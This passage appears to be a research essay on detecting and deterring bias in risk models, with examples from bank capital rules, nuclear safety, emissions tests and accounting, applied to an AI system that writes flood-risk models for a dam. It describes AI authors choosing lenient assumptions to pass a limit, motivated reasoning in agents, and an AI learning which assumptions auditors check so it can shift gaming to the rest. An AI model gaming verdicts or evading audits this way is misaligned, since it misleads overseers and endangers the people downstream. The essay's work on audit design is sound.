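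Grant Thornton's *Pillar 2A Phase 1* reports that UK regulators found the standard method may also understate the risk from certain lending to foreign governments and public bodies, and from unused consumer credit that a bank can cancel at any time. The standard method counts 10% of this unused credit as if customers had borrowed it, but the regulators use 20% as their reference point. Without that correction, a bank could meet the floor and still hold too little capital for these risks.

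### Twenty per cent more heat

Nuclear regulators have also prescribed pessimistic inputs. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, and if a pipe breaks, emergency pumps have to carry this decay heat away. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission issued a rule for analysing such accidents. Analysts had to assume 20% more decay heat than a proposed 1971 industry standard gave, and make other pessimistic assumptions. They then had to show that the fuel's metal casing would still stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C).

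The rule fixed the decay-heat curve, so an operator couldn't lower the result by choosing a favourable one, and it was easy to check that an analyst had used the right figure. But later experiments showed that the prescribed methods greatly overstated the temperatures, and the NRC concluded that they unnecessarily restricted how some reactors ran. In 1988 it allowed operators to use realistic "best-estimate" models instead if they quantified the uncertainty and showed a high probability (95% in NRC guidance) of staying within the limits. Operators could also keep using the old method.

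The alternative can give a more accurate answer, but it leaves the operator to decide which uncertainties to include and how wide to make them. An auditor then has to examine those choices instead of checking for a prescribed number.

A prescribed input protects only against the error it addresses. Adding 20% to the decay heat in a calculation would not have revealed the operators' mistakes at Three Mile Island. An input can also be pessimistic for one hazard and optimistic for another. If a dam model always starts with a full reservoir, the reservoir has less room for storm water. But if the controller keeps the gates open whenever the reservoir is full, no run will test whether closed gates can open.

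### What caution costs

The highest risk estimate from the sixteen dam models is about six times the lowest. Worst-case verification requires even the highest estimate to meet the limit of 0.0010, so a controller would pass only if its lowest estimate were below about 0.00017. Some controllers whose true risk is within the limit will therefore fail. If they are safer than the people or machines they would replace, rejecting them leaves the towns in more danger.

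Solko-Breslin and colleagues found that their bound on risk can drift towards 1.0 over long sequences of actions, even when each initial risk is tiny. For example, if the chance of failure is at most 1 in 10,000 in any hour and nobody knows how the hours are linked, the worst-case chance of at least one failure reaches 1 after 10,000 hours, or about 14 months. When calculating the bound becomes too slow, the system could ask a person to approve each action, but people who see too many requests tend to approve them without thinking.

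Bounds can also hide real differences in risk. Suppose two banks each have a standard result of €100 billion, and accurate models would give €40 billion for one and €70 billion for the other. The floor requires both to use €72.5 billion, so the safer bank gets no benefit from its lower risk. It could swap some safe loans for riskier ones with the same standard weight without needing more capital. Similarly, if a dam's operator installs better sensors but the standard model doesn't represent sensors, the floor doesn't change.

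These drawbacks are worth accepting only if the bound covers the hazard, and a set of models has a boundary just as a single model does. Suppose the reference model puts the risk of another controller at 0.0018, with half of the floods reaching only the lower town. If every model in the set stops at 20 kilometres and so leaves out the lower town, the worst case is 0.0009 and the controller passes. A floor based on a standard model with the same boundary would be 0.00065, so it wouldn't help either. As with an adversarial search, someone with no stake in the verdict should define the set or the standard model.

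Once a bound starts to reject systems, the firms affected will press regulators to relax it. The EU has twice postponed its new capital requirements for trading, and the UK has delayed its rules for trading models until 2028. Forvis Mazars attributes such delays to concern about international competitiveness. The NRC had a better reason to relax its cooling rule, because experiments had shown that the old methods were too pessimistic. A dam regulator could likewise lower a bound after tests showed that the gates work in severe storms, but a neighbouring country's lower bound is not evidence about this dam's safety.

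## Can a bias be detected across many models that each look sound?

A conservative bound allows for a biased author but doesn't show whether the author is biased, and a single world model rarely does either. Suppose each of the four choices in the dam model has two defensible options, and an honest author is equally likely to pick the one that lowers the estimated risk or the one that raises it. All four choices would then lower the estimate in one model out of sixteen, so about six of every 100 honest authors would submit such a model.

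Ten models by the same author contain forty choices. If 28 of those choices lower the estimate, the lean is weaker (70% instead of 100%), but the evidence is much stronger, because an honest author has only about a 0.008 probability of reaching 28 or more. An auditor can therefore find directional bias, a tendency to favour one verdict more often than chance or honest error explains, even if reviewers rightly approved each of the ten models.

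### Why counting is not enough

The figure of 0.008 is based on the choices being independent, but they are often linked. An author who lacks survey data beyond 20 kilometres may also lack hourly rainfall data, and so use daily time steps. If the choices within each model have a correlation of 0.3, forty of them carry as much information as about 21 independent ones, and the probability rises to about 0.03. If the author repeats the same four habits in every model, ten models provide little more evidence than one.

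Honest authors also rarely pick the lower-risk option exactly half the time, because every model leaves things out, and leaving out a town or a kind of harm can't raise the risk estimate. If honest authors pick the lower-risk option 60% of the time, the probability of 28 or more lower-risk choices is about 0.13, so a count that high would not be unusual.

The m-value, which measures how extreme a result is among defensible analyses, replaces this assumed rate with a measured one. Miao and colleagues prove that typical analyses have m-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so an auditor can pool the m-values from many reports and test whether they are evenly spread. The size of any excess still depends on the comparison. In the immigration study, 40% of the significant human results fell in the most extreme 5% of analyses, compared with 16.7% of the agents' own significant results. The excess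 was therefore 2.4-fold, not the eightfold that a comparison with an even spread would suggest.

Counting also ignores how much each choice matters. If thirty choices each raise the estimate by 1% and ten each cut it by 20%, three quarters of the choices look cautious, but the estimate falls to about a seventh of its original value. An auditor should add the logarithms of the effects instead of counting the choices.

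### Several banks, one loan

An auditor can compare authors who described the same thing instead of guessing how an honest author would choose. Several banks often share one large loan, and each estimates the probability that the borrower will default. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared the estimates of 15 large banks on 14,870 shared loans in the United States and measured how far each estimate was from the median for that loan. The most optimistic bank's estimates were on average 25% below the median, and the most cautious bank's were 69% above it.

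Banks with less capital, which gain more from a low estimate of default probability, gave lower estimates. Across whole portfolios, the gap between banks with low and high capital reached one percentage point, which could change the risk weight of a typical loan by a third.

Plosser and Santos tested several innocent explanations. Poor modelling skill should make estimates inaccurate, but not consistently low. A bank that likes risk might hold little capital and be honestly optimistic, but individual banks' estimates also moved with their capital over time. Banks might keep only the loans they feel optimistic about, but the pattern was at least as strong among banks that had just arranged the loan and so had less freedom to stay out of it. The finding also appears in the published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018).

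A consistent difference between authors isn't enough by itself to show bias. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) compared nine banks on 659 shared loans and found that only a few had default estimates consistently above or below the median bank's. Most did differ consistently in how much they expected to lose after a default. By these estimates, the most cautious bank would need twice as much capital as the most optimistic one for the same loans. But some banks may really be better at recovering money. Banks also took larger shares of the loans on which they expected smaller losses, which suggests that they believed their own estimates.

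For AI authors, comparison with a median has a more serious weakness, because no author stands out if they all share the same bias.

### On either side of a threshold

An auditor can also compare authors near a threshold where a rule abruptly changes their reward. A bank enters a "yellow zone", with closer scrutiny and a higher capital charge, once its trading model has missed five times in a year. A bank with three misses in the last three quarters can still hope to avoid this, so it has a strong reason to forecast carefully. A bank with four has less to lose from another miss, because it will probably face the scrutiny anyway.

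*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) compared banks on either side of the threshold, assuming that the quality of their models doesn't change suddenly there. Among banks with two to seven recent misses, those above the threshold averaged 2.48 misses in the next quarter, and those below it averaged 0.50.

The difference is large, but only 24 of the 445 bank-quarters (one bank in one quarter) were in the yellow group. A model that has just failed four times may also be worse than one that has failed three. Begley and colleagues still found a difference after allowing for each bank's usual record and for conditions in each quarter, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

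When an AI writes the models, an auditor can set any limit for them to meet. The auditor could give the same AI the same river records with limits of 0.0005, 0.0010 and 0.0020. The river's flood risk doesn't depend on the limit, so if the estimates clustered just below whichever limit applied, the AI was probably fitting them to it.

### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

Trading forecasts can soon be checked against actual losses. A bank that takes more risk should forecast larger losses, so losses should still exceed an honest 99% forecast on only one day in a hundred. Extra misses therefore suggest that the bank is understating its risk rather than taking more of it. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more misses in the next quarter, compared with an average of 0.54.

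This method fails for rare catastrophes. The chance of forty years without a flood is 85% if the yearly flood risk is 0.0040, as in the reference model, and 97% if it is 0.00067, as in the author's model, so a flood-free record hardly favours either model. An auditor would have to watch for about 750 years to have a 95% chance of seeing even one flood at the higher rate. Pooling 100 similar dams would cut that to seven or eight years, but a town would still have to flood to provide the evidence.

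Checking smaller events doesn't solve the problem, because a good record on ordinary storms can't show which of the dam's two rainfall curves is right. *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* (Colliard, 2015) analyses the same problem for banks. It shows that a regulator can normally get banks to report honest models by penalising those whose losses were unlikely under the model they reported. But if the models differ only on extreme losses, the regulator learns that a bank was too optimistic only once the bank has failed and can't pay a penalty.

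### Honest error or strategy?

Even a proven understatement may be an honest mistake. Colliard points out that people with small samples naturally underestimate rare events.

Colliard distinguishes strategic bias from honest mistakes by asking whether the error grows when the model's author has more to gain. In his theory, a strategic bank chooses a more optimistic model when it has less capital, when demand for loans rises, when supervision is weak, and when its capital requirement responds more strongly to its estimates. A new floor on capital can have the same effect on banks it doesn't bind, because it restricts lending by safer banks, which raises interest rates and makes lending more profitable for riskier banks. Honest mistakes should not vary with any of these factors.

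The evidence on capital, including the studies by Mariathasan and colleagues and by Behn and colleagues, fits this theory well. The evidence on the shape of the formula is mixed. German banks understated risk most for the safest borrowers, for whom a small change saves the most capital, while Plosser and Santos found the strongest effect among risky borrowers. Colliard suggests that supervisors in the two countries may audit differently. Some of his tests also need careful interpretation, because a lending boom fills the data with good years, which can make honest authors optimistic too.

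An AI author has no capital ratio, but an auditor with its logs can see how far its first draft was from passing. If the AI makes many lenient revisions after a narrow failure and few after a comfortable pass, its leniency correlates with its need for a better verdict. That correlation doesn't prove bias, because a failed draft may contain a real mistake that deserves fixing.

### Reversing the stake

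An auditor can have an AI write a world model of the same facts hundreds of times, switching which verdict is favourable between runs. Experiments that reverse the direction of pressure in this way are rare. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), which tests AI agents on audit judgements, identifies only one earlier example, a study of statistical reporting.

In the closest precedent, *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) reversed the facts instead of the pressure. Yang gave four AI agents invented medical records and asked whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The numbers were identical, but Yang told some agents the exposure was alcohol and others that it was a COVID-19 vaccine. All four had earlier judged alcohol the more likely cause.

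In one set of records, the exposure really was harmful, and adjusting for medical visits and medication after the exposure hid much of the harm. In another set, the exposure was harmless, and the same adjustment created a false appearance of harm. An agent that simply thought the adjustment suited vaccines better than alcohol should have used it more for vaccines in both sets. The shares of runs whose final answer used it were:

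| Agent | Harmful exposure: alcohol | Harmful exposure: vaccine | Harmless exposure: alcohol | Harmless exposure: vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini and GLM used the adjustment more often when it supported what they already believed. Claude did so only when the exposure was harmful, and GPT never did. Yang calls the evidence for motivated reasoning suggestive, which seems right given how much the agents differed.

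For the dam, a reversed-stake test could work like this:

1. The auditor fixes the river records, the controller, the limit and the software for every run.
2. The auditor writes 20 pairs of briefs. Within a pair, the briefs differ only in whether the operator hopes to keep the controller or hopes to replace it. Each pair uses different wording.
3. The AI writes ten world models from each brief, 400 in all, each in a fresh session. It can run the verifier and revise, as it would in real work, and the software logs every draft.
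4. For each pair, the auditor takes the average logarithm of the final risk estimates under "replace" and subtracts the average under "keep". The test statistic is the mean of the 20 differences.

A positive mean shows that, on average, the estimates moved towards the verdict the operator wanted. To test whether chance could explain this, the auditor recalculates the mean for every possible combination of signs on the 20 differences, about a million in all. If the stated hope had no effect, each difference was equally likely to have the opposite sign. The auditor reports a bias only if the actual mean is among the highest 1% of these means, which sets the false-alarm rate at 1%.

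This test avoids the problems with counting. It needs no neutral rate, because it compares the author with itself. Correlations between the choices in a model don't distort the result, because each model contributes a single number. That number is the logarithm of the estimated risk, so choices that change the risk more count for more. The auditor can then check the logs to see which assumptions changed, for example whether the author chose the light-tailed rainfall curve more often under "keep".

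The varied wording guards against a different kind of false alarm. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that a language model changed 14.9% of its answers to medical questions when they changed the patient's gender, and 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence. With only one pair of briefs, an auditor could easily mistake a change caused by the wording for one caused by the stake.

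If the estimates scatter as in the earlier best-of-many calculation, and the bias is similar under every wording, 400 runs would detect a 20% gap about nine times in ten. At the $1.68 a run that Miao and colleagues paid, the 400 runs would cost about $670, although a world model would probably cost more than a survey analysis. A regulator who tested 50 honest AI systems would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Retesting any system that fails would cut that chance to about 0.5%.

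### When the author recognises the test or has no stated stake

An AI system might notice the sentence about the operator's hopes and deliberately ignore it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) notes that frontier models increasingly resist biasing cues in prompts. A positive result would still be good evidence of bias, but a negative one might show only that the system can resist an obvious hint. The auditor could make the hint less obvious by putting it in ordinary project documents, such as a delivery schedule that assumes the controller will pass.

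The bias may also not depend on the brief. A system whose training rewarded passes could favour them whatever the operator wants, and reversing the briefs would then show no gap. The auditor can instead reverse the facts, as Yang did. In an invented second version of the dam's rainfall records, the auditor moves the enormous early flood into the last forty years, so that the short, clean record now gives the higher risk. A system that favours clean data should still choose the short record, while one that favours passes should switch to the long one.

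Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, developed a method that needs no stated stake either. After an agent has analysed a data set and chosen an analysis, they reset it and run it again on random parts of the data. They then see whether it picks the same analysis more often when the result looks favourable. The selection multiplier, λ (lambda), is

λ = P(picks the analysis, given a result at least as favourable) / P(picks the analysis)

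and the corrected p-value is λ times the reported one. If an agent reports 0.03 and λ is 2, the corrected value is 0.06, which no longer passes the usual 0.05 test.

Four frontier agents were asked for a compelling finding in simulated data with no real effects, and they reported a significant one in 54% to 98% of runs. The correction brought the false-positive rate close to 5%. On the immigration survey, OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna was 2.42 times as likely to pick an analysis if its result was significant, even though the model had explicitly tried to restrain its search. An AI author's stated good intentions are therefore weak evidence that it is unbiased.

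An auditor could borrow the idea of replaying the author but not the whole correction. Gunsilius and colleagues exclude data whose units depend on one another across time or space, which is often the case in river records. They also assume that the agent truthfully reports which analysis it used, and their formula corrects p-values rather than estimates of flood risk.

If training has taught a system to use the light-tailed curve every time, whatever the brief or the data, neither replaying the author nor reversing the facts would catch the habit. The auditor could compare the system with an earlier version from before the developer began rewarding passes. That would isolate the effect of the training, but only if the developer kept the earlier version and shared it.

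### What to do after a positive result

The auditor could correct the estimates. Suppose further runs with a neutral brief show that wanting a pass lowers this author's estimates by a third on average. Correcting for this raises the submitted 0.00067 to about 0.0010, which is the limit. But an average correction is wrong for most individual models. It is too large for those in which the author chose fairly, and much too small for one that omits a town.

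A pattern across forty choices doesn't show which of them the bias affected. Rejecting every model by the author would be safer, but it would also reject some sound ones.

Closer audit is a better first response, and the burden of proof should fall on the author. Under the Basel guidelines, a bank in the yellow zone has to show that its model is sound. Its capital multiplier also rises in steps from 3 towards 4 as its misses accumulate. Banks that already expected the extra scrutiny seem to have become less careful, so Begley and colleagues' results suggest a weakness in this arrangement. The consequences for a biased author should therefore keep growing with each new finding.

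In the dam example, the auditor should withhold approval if a reasonable correction would push the estimate over the limit. The operator could then commission a new model from an author that has passed the test, or show that the controller still passes when the model uses the less favourable option for each assumption that changed with the stake.

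## Where does gaming move when auditors check only some assumptions?

An operator can drop every assumption that an auditor objects to and still get a pass by changing assumptions the auditor does not check. This shift in gaming is called displacement.

In the dam example, the author's four choices cut the estimated yearly flood risk from 0.0040 to 0.00067, below the limit of 0.0010. Suppose the auditors check only boundaries and priors. They put the lower town and the heavy-tailed rainfall curve back into the model, the estimate rises to 0.0022, and the controller fails. The author then submits a new model with three more simplifications. In this model, the gates open instantly instead of taking twenty minutes, rain falls evenly across the whole catchment, and the reservoir's surface stays flat in high winds. If each simplification cuts the estimate by 30%, the estimate falls to 0.00077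 and the controller passes.

The audit has hardly reduced the total bias. The first model understated the risk about sixfold, and the new one does so about fivefold. Reviewers may also find the new model harder to fault, because its missing waves are harder to notice than the first model's missing town.

### When a partial audit helps

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies what happens when an employer wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. In one of its examples, teachers who are paid by their students' test scores may spend more time on the basic skills in the test and less on encouraging curiosity or teaching writing.

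When a worker is rewarded for one task, the effect on their other tasks depends on whether effort on the first makes the others harder or easier. If it makes another task harder, the two are substitutes, and the reward draws effort away from that task. If it makes the other task easier, the reward encourages effort on both. If it does neither, effort on the other task stays the same.

The same reasoning applies to penalties for gaming. Let g₁ be the amount of gaming in the assumptions that auditors check and g₂ the amount in the rest. Suppose each unit is worth b to the author, and the author's total cost, in effort and risk of exposure, is

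½g₁² + ½g₂² + k·g₁·g₂

where k measures how far the two kinds are substitutes. Without an audit, the author chooses b/(1 + k) of each kind. If an audit eliminates g₁, the author chooses b of the unchecked kind, so the share of the original gaming that remains is (1 + k)/2.

| k | Unchecked gaming after the audit | Share of total gaming that remains |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (each kind makes the other easier) | Halves | 25% |
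| 0 (independent) | Stays the same | 50% |
| 0.5 (partial substitutes) | Rises by half | 75% |
| 1 (perfect substitutes) | Doubles | 100% |

In this model, a partial audit lowers total gaming if k is below 1 and only moves it if k equals 1. The value of k could be close to 1 if reviewers become suspicious only when the final estimate looks too low, whichever assumptions produced it. But k could be negative if leaving out the lower town also gives the author an excuse to leave out the tributary that joins the river there.

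The formula treats every reduction in the estimate as equally valuable, but an author who only wants a pass just has to get the estimate under the limit. If the unchecked assumptions can still do that, and the pass is worth the trouble, a partial audit moves the gaming to those assumptions. With only two of the extra simplifications, the dam's estimate would have been 0.0011, still over the limit, and the audit would have worked.

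When auditors check only some of a world model's assumptions, the AI that wrote it will rarely run out of others to game. It can try another assumption with very little effort, and a large share of an analyst's decisions fall outside any list that auditors draw up in advance. A short, fixed list of checks will therefore probably move most of the gaming to assumptions that aren't on the list.

### From the accounts to the business

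US companies faced closer scrutiny of their accounts after the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. A company can raise its reported profit through accounting adjustments that an accountant can challenge, such as assuming that fewer customers will fail to pay. It can also raise profit through business decisions that managers are free to make, such as cutting advertising or making more goods than it needs, which spreads fixed costs over more units.

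In *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, Cohen, Dey and Lys (2007) looked for a shift between accrual-based and real earnings management in 8,157 non-financial companies from 1987 to 2005. They estimated each company's normal accounting adjustments, production costs and spending from its industry and sales, and treated any difference from those estimates as possible manipulation. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, unexplained adjustments were smaller by about 1.5% of a company's assets, after allowing for the earlier trend. Production costs were higher by 3.2% of assets, and spending on things like advertising and research was lower by 1.1%.

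Companies that barely avoided reporting a loss had the strongest reason to manipulate their profits. Their upward adjustments averaged 7.3% of assets before the law and 5.2% after it, while an index of real manipulation rose.

Displaced gaming can do more damage than the gaming it replaces. In a survey that Cohen and colleagues cite, 80% of managers said they would cut spending on research, advertising or maintenance to meet a profit target. Skipping maintenance harms the factory itself, whereas a generous estimate of unpaid bills affects only the accounts. Likewise, an operator who can no longer adjust the flood model could retrain the controller to release water early, which looks safe in any model that does not extend to the lower town.

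The evidence for a general shift is mixed. Cohen and colleagues could not separate the law's effect from the effects of the bad publicity and greater vigilance that followed the scandals, or tell whether total manipulation had changed. Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, supported many of those conclusions, but found that the trends depended partly on how the analysis was designed and that companies substituted one method for the other less after the law. *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods* found that real manipulation fell too, and that accounting adjustments later returned to their old level.

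A narrower study gives some support for displacement. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US public companies, must review each company's filings at least once every three years, and it sends a comment letter if something needs explaining. The letters often concern accounting, and the SEC doesn't judge whether a transaction was a good idea.

In a study of 9,173 company-years, Cunningham, Johnson and colleagues (2015, *The Switch Up*) found that companies made smaller accounting adjustments and did more real manipulation in the two years after receiving a letter. When they compared these companies with others of similar size that had received no letter, the changes went in the same directions, but the evidence was weak (p-values of 0.08 and 0.09).

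### A stricter rule for banks

In 2013 US regulators introduced a rule meant to make banks' models capture trading risk better. *Banks' Next Top Model* (Sizova, 2022) compared six US banks with eleven Canadian and European ones between 2002 and 2019. After the rule, the US banks reported about 35% less risk relative to the others, but their losses exceeded their forecasts about 1.5 times as often. If their trading had simply become safer, their losses should not have exceeded forecasts more often.

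Sizova suggests that the rule's extra complexity gave banks more room to misreport. That would be displacement, but the study doesn't identify which assumptions the banks changed. The increase was also small in absolute terms. Misses averaged about 0.2 a quarter after 2011, so a 50% increase is roughly one extra miss every ten quarters.

### Carmakers and the new test

When the EU replaced its old laboratory emissions test for cars in 2017, it removed many of the testing choices that had lowered official figures. But it set its 2025 and 2030 targets as percentage cuts from a 2021 starting point, which temporarily gave carmakers a reason to declare high emissions. Suppose a carmaker's cars emit 120 grams of CO2 per kilometre in the new test, but it declares 126. A 15% cut then gives it a target of 107 grams instead of 102. To prevent this, the EU later based the starting point on measured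 emissions instead of declared ones.

An auditor who looked only for figures that were too low would have missed this. The same could happen at the dam if a regulator required the operator to halve its first risk estimate within five years. The author would then gain by setting the first estimate just under the limit and using a much more lenient model later.

The new test also kept an assumption that favoured plug-in hybrids, which have both a battery that drivers can charge and an engine. Laboratories test these cars with the battery charged and again with it depleted. The official figure is

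u × (emissions when charged) + (1 − u) × (emissions when depleted)

where u, the utility factor, is the share of driving that regulators assume a car does on electricity. If a car emits 10 grams with a charged battery and 150 with a depleted one, its official figure is 24 grams when u is 90% and 80 grams when u is 50%.

Real gaps are about this large. TNW's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating* gives the example of a car that emits 145 grams but counts as 24 towards its maker's target. According to Autotypos' *Για ποια plug-in υβριδικά θέλει η Κομισιόν να «παγώσει» τους κανόνες ρύπων;*, the European Commission's first report on road data found that plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 emitted on average 3.5 times their laboratory figure. The Commission blamed much of the gap on drivers charging less often than the formula assumed.

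Regulators chose this assumption, so carmakers could benefit from it by selling more plug-in hybrids, without manipulating a test. This is weaker evidence that gaming moved than a change in how carmakers ran their tests would be, but it shows how much one unchecked assumption can matter in an otherwise stricter test.

A correction lowering the utility factor was due on 29 November 2026. The day before, the Commission proposed to keep the 2025 values until the end of 2029 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres, as Potter (2026) reports in *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030*. From 2030, the Commission would regularly update the factor using road data. The proposal would apply retroactively, but member states and the European Parliament can still object, according to Fakti.bg's *EU postpones stricter CO2 rules for plug-in hybrids*.

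The Commission says the delay will give carmakers time to invest and encourage longer electric ranges. In March, carmakers and their suppliers had asked the Commission's president for a freeze in a letter titled *Freezing of the PHEV Utility Factor under EURO 7 and EURO 6* (2026). Germany's car industry association welcomed the proposal but complained that it would expire too soon, according to ecomento's *Neue Emissionsberechnung für Plug-in-Hybride soll erst 2030 kommen* (2026).

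After regulators correct an assumption that favours firms, the firms can lobby to restore it. The freeze would also give them a new threshold to aim for, because only cars with a range of at least 80 kilometres would qualify. Firms could reach that range by fitting a bigger battery, which reduces emissions only if the driver charges it.

### Remedies when the author can learn

An AI author might learn from past audits if its developer trains it on the results or someone puts old audit reports in its prompt. A remedy that worked once may then stop working.

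Keeping a fixed list of checks secret protects against gaming only temporarily. Suppose a model has 40 assumptions and the auditors always check the same ten. An author who makes a different assumption too lenient each time, and sees whether the auditors object, can learn the list in at most 40 audits. A developer whose AI writes models for many operators could go through that many audits quickly. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the auditors are checking the right assumptions.

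**Rotating and random checks.** An author can learn a regular rotation of checks. Random timing isn't enough to prevent gaming if the subject of the checks stays the same. For example, companies know that the SEC will probably ask about accounting, even though they don't know when it will write to them.

A random choice of assumptions is harder to game, as long as the auditors make it after the author has submitted the model. The author can learn beforehand that the auditors will check a quarter of the assumptions, but not which ones. The dam's new model contains five lenient assumptions, and for four of these, correcting that assumption alone makes the controller fail. If the auditors draw ten of the 40 assumptions at random, they have a 70% chance of including at least one of those four.

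The author could still prepare for random checks by setting the estimate lower than needed. If auditors only correct what they find, checking a quarter of the assumptions removes on average a quarter of the bias, measured in logarithms. To end at 0.0010 after the audit, the author would submit an estimate of about 0.0006. Finding a lenient choice should therefore trigger a full audit as well as a correction. Random checks also miss any assumption that isn't on the list.

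The best field evidence for random checks comes from an experiment by Duflo and colleagues in which false pollution reports fell. But the experiment combined random checks with other changes, and its auditors were people rather than AI systems.

Auditors can check the whole verdict by comparing the final estimate with one from a separately written model, or by running the reversed-stake test, which uses only final estimates. The AI then gains little from learning where auditors look, because moving bias from one assumption to another leaves the total unchanged. Fuel meters in European cars similarly measure the overall result. Their readings showed a gap between official and real-world fuel use in plug-in hybrids that a check of tyres and test temperatures would have missed.

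This remedy should therefore lose less effectiveness than the others as the author learns, unless both models omit the same thing or the author learns to recognise the test.

**Penalties tied to outcomes.** A penalty for bad outcomes would also cover every assumption at once, but it has to be large enough. Sizova estimates that the extra capital banks had to hold because of their misses averaged at least $11 million a quarter. Among banks that published the figures, switching to looser models cut capital requirements by more than $125 million on average. Five of the 17 banks faced no extra requirement for misses, and the later Basel III rules halve that requirement.

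It is also unclear whether such penalties improve the models. Sizova found that banks with more misses were less likely to switch to a stricter model, but an earlier version of the paper (Sizova 2021) found that they were slightly more likely to.

At the dam's true risk of 0.0040 a year, deterring an operator who cares only about money would take a fine of more than 250 times the controller's yearly profit, and the operator might go bankrupt before paying it. Floods are also too rare for an AI author to learn much from them.

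Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest removing the reward. In one of their examples, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder pays attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus for finishing on time. By the same logic, a developer shouldn't reward an AI author for passing an audit that covers only some assumptions, because the reward would teach the AI to game the rest.

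Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that an employer can restrict what workers do when it can't measure their work well. A dam regulator could prescribe hourly steps and realistic gate speeds, which would leave fewer assumptions open to gaming.

None of these studies tested an AI author that learns from audits, but researchers could do so cheaply. They could have agents write the dam model after giving half of them reports of past audits that checked only boundaries and priors. If the agents with reports made fewer lenient choices in those two areas but more in other parts of the model, and their final estimates were as low as the other group's, the audits would only have moved the gaming to assumptions they didn't check.
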